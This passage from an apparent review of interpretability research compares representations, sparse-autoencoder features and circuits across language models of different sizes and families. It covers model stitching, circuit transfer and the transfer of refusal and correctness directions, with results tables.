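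Model stitching can succeed even when the joining layer doesn't reproduce the representation that the receiving layers normally get. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) fed the output of late layers in small residual networks into much earlier layers of other networks and still got high accuracy. A late layer has already separated cats from trucks, so the joining layer only has to turn each group into some pattern that the receiving network classifies correctly, even if no real image would produce that pattern there. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) confirms that training the joining layer on the task can produce such abnormal activations, and proposes training it to reproduce the receiving network's own activations instead. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that compatibility in one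 direction is not enough, and recommends testing both.

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) followed both recommendations for pairs of language models from the same family. The researchers trained linear maps to predict each model's residual stream from the other's, then measured the joined models' loss when predicting text, where lower is better.

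| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller model's early layers, larger model's later layers | Larger model's early layers, smaller model's later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The joined models still predicted text fairly well, so the representations are partly interchangeable. None did better than the smaller model alone, but this doesn't conflict with the improvements from wider networks in the image experiments. A map that reproduces the smaller model's activations can at best give that model its usual input, so this method can't show whether the larger model's representation is better.

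### Do the same features recur?

Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into a large dictionary of features, which allows a finer comparison than one between whole layers. But Leask and colleagues note that autoencoders for different models aren't directly comparable, because each describes directions in its own model's activations.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starts and found that they shared only 30% of their features. A feature that seems missing from a second model may therefore be missing only from that model's autoencoder.

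Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using their linear maps to transfer a dictionary from a smaller model to a larger one. The transferred dictionary was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because a dictionary from Pythia-70M can use only 512 of the 768 dimensions in Pythia-160M. But using it as a starting point for further training saved 30–50% of the computation needed to reach a high standard. In GPT-2, features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Larger models may therefore use some of their extra dimensions for more specific meanings.

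Shared features can also have different effects. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four models of about 1 billion parameters from different families. It explained almost as much of the variance as separate dictionaries did. Between models, the correlation in how clearly a written description identified a feature was about 0.93, but the correlation in the feature's effect on the model's output was only 0.48. They did not test larger models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also trained a single dictionary for several families. For a typical feature among 590 candidates, two models shared 57% of the inputs that activated it most. Both methods were designed to find a common dictionary, so their results show that one is possible but don't measure how much separately trained dictionaries would overlap.

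### Do the same circuits recur?

A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, that can produce a particular behaviour without the rest of the model. In one common test, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits for this task and three others in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of different sizes tended to use the same kinds of heads in the same overall procedure. Across sizes, heads that copy the right name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. But the heads filling a role could change during training, and larger models had larger circuits.

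The functions of components are more consistent across models than their positions. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found that attention heads that attend to the previous token develop at similar points in training across models, but their positions are less consistent. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that two code models had circuits for the same concepts, but the circuits were in different places and organised differently.

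Circuits with different components can still carry out the same procedure. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the text. Within each model, the circuits found with common tokens differed from those found with rare tokens, but circuits found with one group of tokens generally worked on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Comparing lists of components can therefore exaggerate the differences between models too.

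Differences between model families can be much larger than differences between sizes. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found that destroying 80% of a model's ability to recall facts required removing 50 attention heads from Pythia-1.4B but only 1 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads in the Qwen models share some of their weights, but acknowledges that the families also differ in training. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important heads for both names and facts were in the first layer, so removing them may have disrupted text processing in general. In the 0.5B model, the main head for names was in layer 23, so size also mattered within the Qwen family.

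Usama and Chang found the opposite pattern, with single heads mattering more in models without shared attention weights. But they counted Qwen2.5 among those models, and when it is reclassified, their results no longer separate the two designs.

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. They trained a matrix to convert importance scores for the smaller model's components into scores for the larger model's. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the predicted circuits with ones found directly in the larger model. Each circuit's score measures how well it reproduces the larger model's behaviour, and higher is better.

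| Models | Random circuit | Predicted circuit | Circuit found directly | Share of the gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

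Shao and colleagues reported the simple ratio of the predicted score to the direct one, which is 28–33% for Qwen. A random circuit would achieve most of that. The perfect result for the 3B Llama model is partly due to the low score of the circuit found directly.

### Applying findings from small models to large ones

*Position* (2025), which argues that leading AI companies should have to release small versions of their models, claims that findings from small models reliably apply to large ones, partly because representations converge as models grow. Similarity scores alone can't support the claim about findings, since they don't measure how a model uses its representations. Better evidence comes from experiments that transfer a finding from a small model to a large one and test whether it still works.

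Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether directions found in one model's activations have the same effect in another, using 11 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. One of these, the refusal direction, is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse even harmless requests. The researchers fitted a linear map between two models' residual streams, used it to transfer the direction, and compared its effect with that of the receiving model's own refusal direction. They did the same with a direction that picks out correct answers. If a transferred direction has half the effect of the receiving model's own, that counts as 50% recovery.

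| Transferred direction | Map fitted to ordinary questions | Map also fitted to relevant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 54% | 102% |
| Correct answers, science | 16% | 88% |
| Correct answers, common misconceptions | 77% | 98% |

The difference in size hardly mattered when the data used to fit the map included relevant prompts. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 101% of the refusal effect in the 70-billion-parameter model, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%. Random directions recovered at most 1%. The choice of fitting data mattered much more than size, since a map fitted only to mathematics problems recovered 2%.

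The near-perfect transfer of refusal is partly a result of the method. If the map correctly predicts the receiving model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, the difference between the two predicted averages is that model's own refusal direction. The 54% recovery without such requests is therefore better evidence of what the models already share. Transfer is also more useful in practice for correct answers, because the receiving model needs no labelled examples.

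These directions also illustrate that a model can have information without using it. Llama-3.1-70B answered 58% of the science questions correctly when Armstrong and colleagues scored its answers in the ordinary way, but 82% of the answers selected with its own correctness direction were right. A small model can therefore help researchers find information in a large one without showing how the large model reaches its answers.

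Applying circuits found in small models to large ones requires more caution. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits in models of about 1 billion parameters with different designs, and warns that if this persists above 70 billion, each leading model will need its own analysis. The largest model in the circuit transfers by Shao and colleagues had only 8 billion parameters. For now, a circuit from a small model is best treated as a hypothesis about a large one, which can be tested by removing or replacing the corresponding components in the large model.
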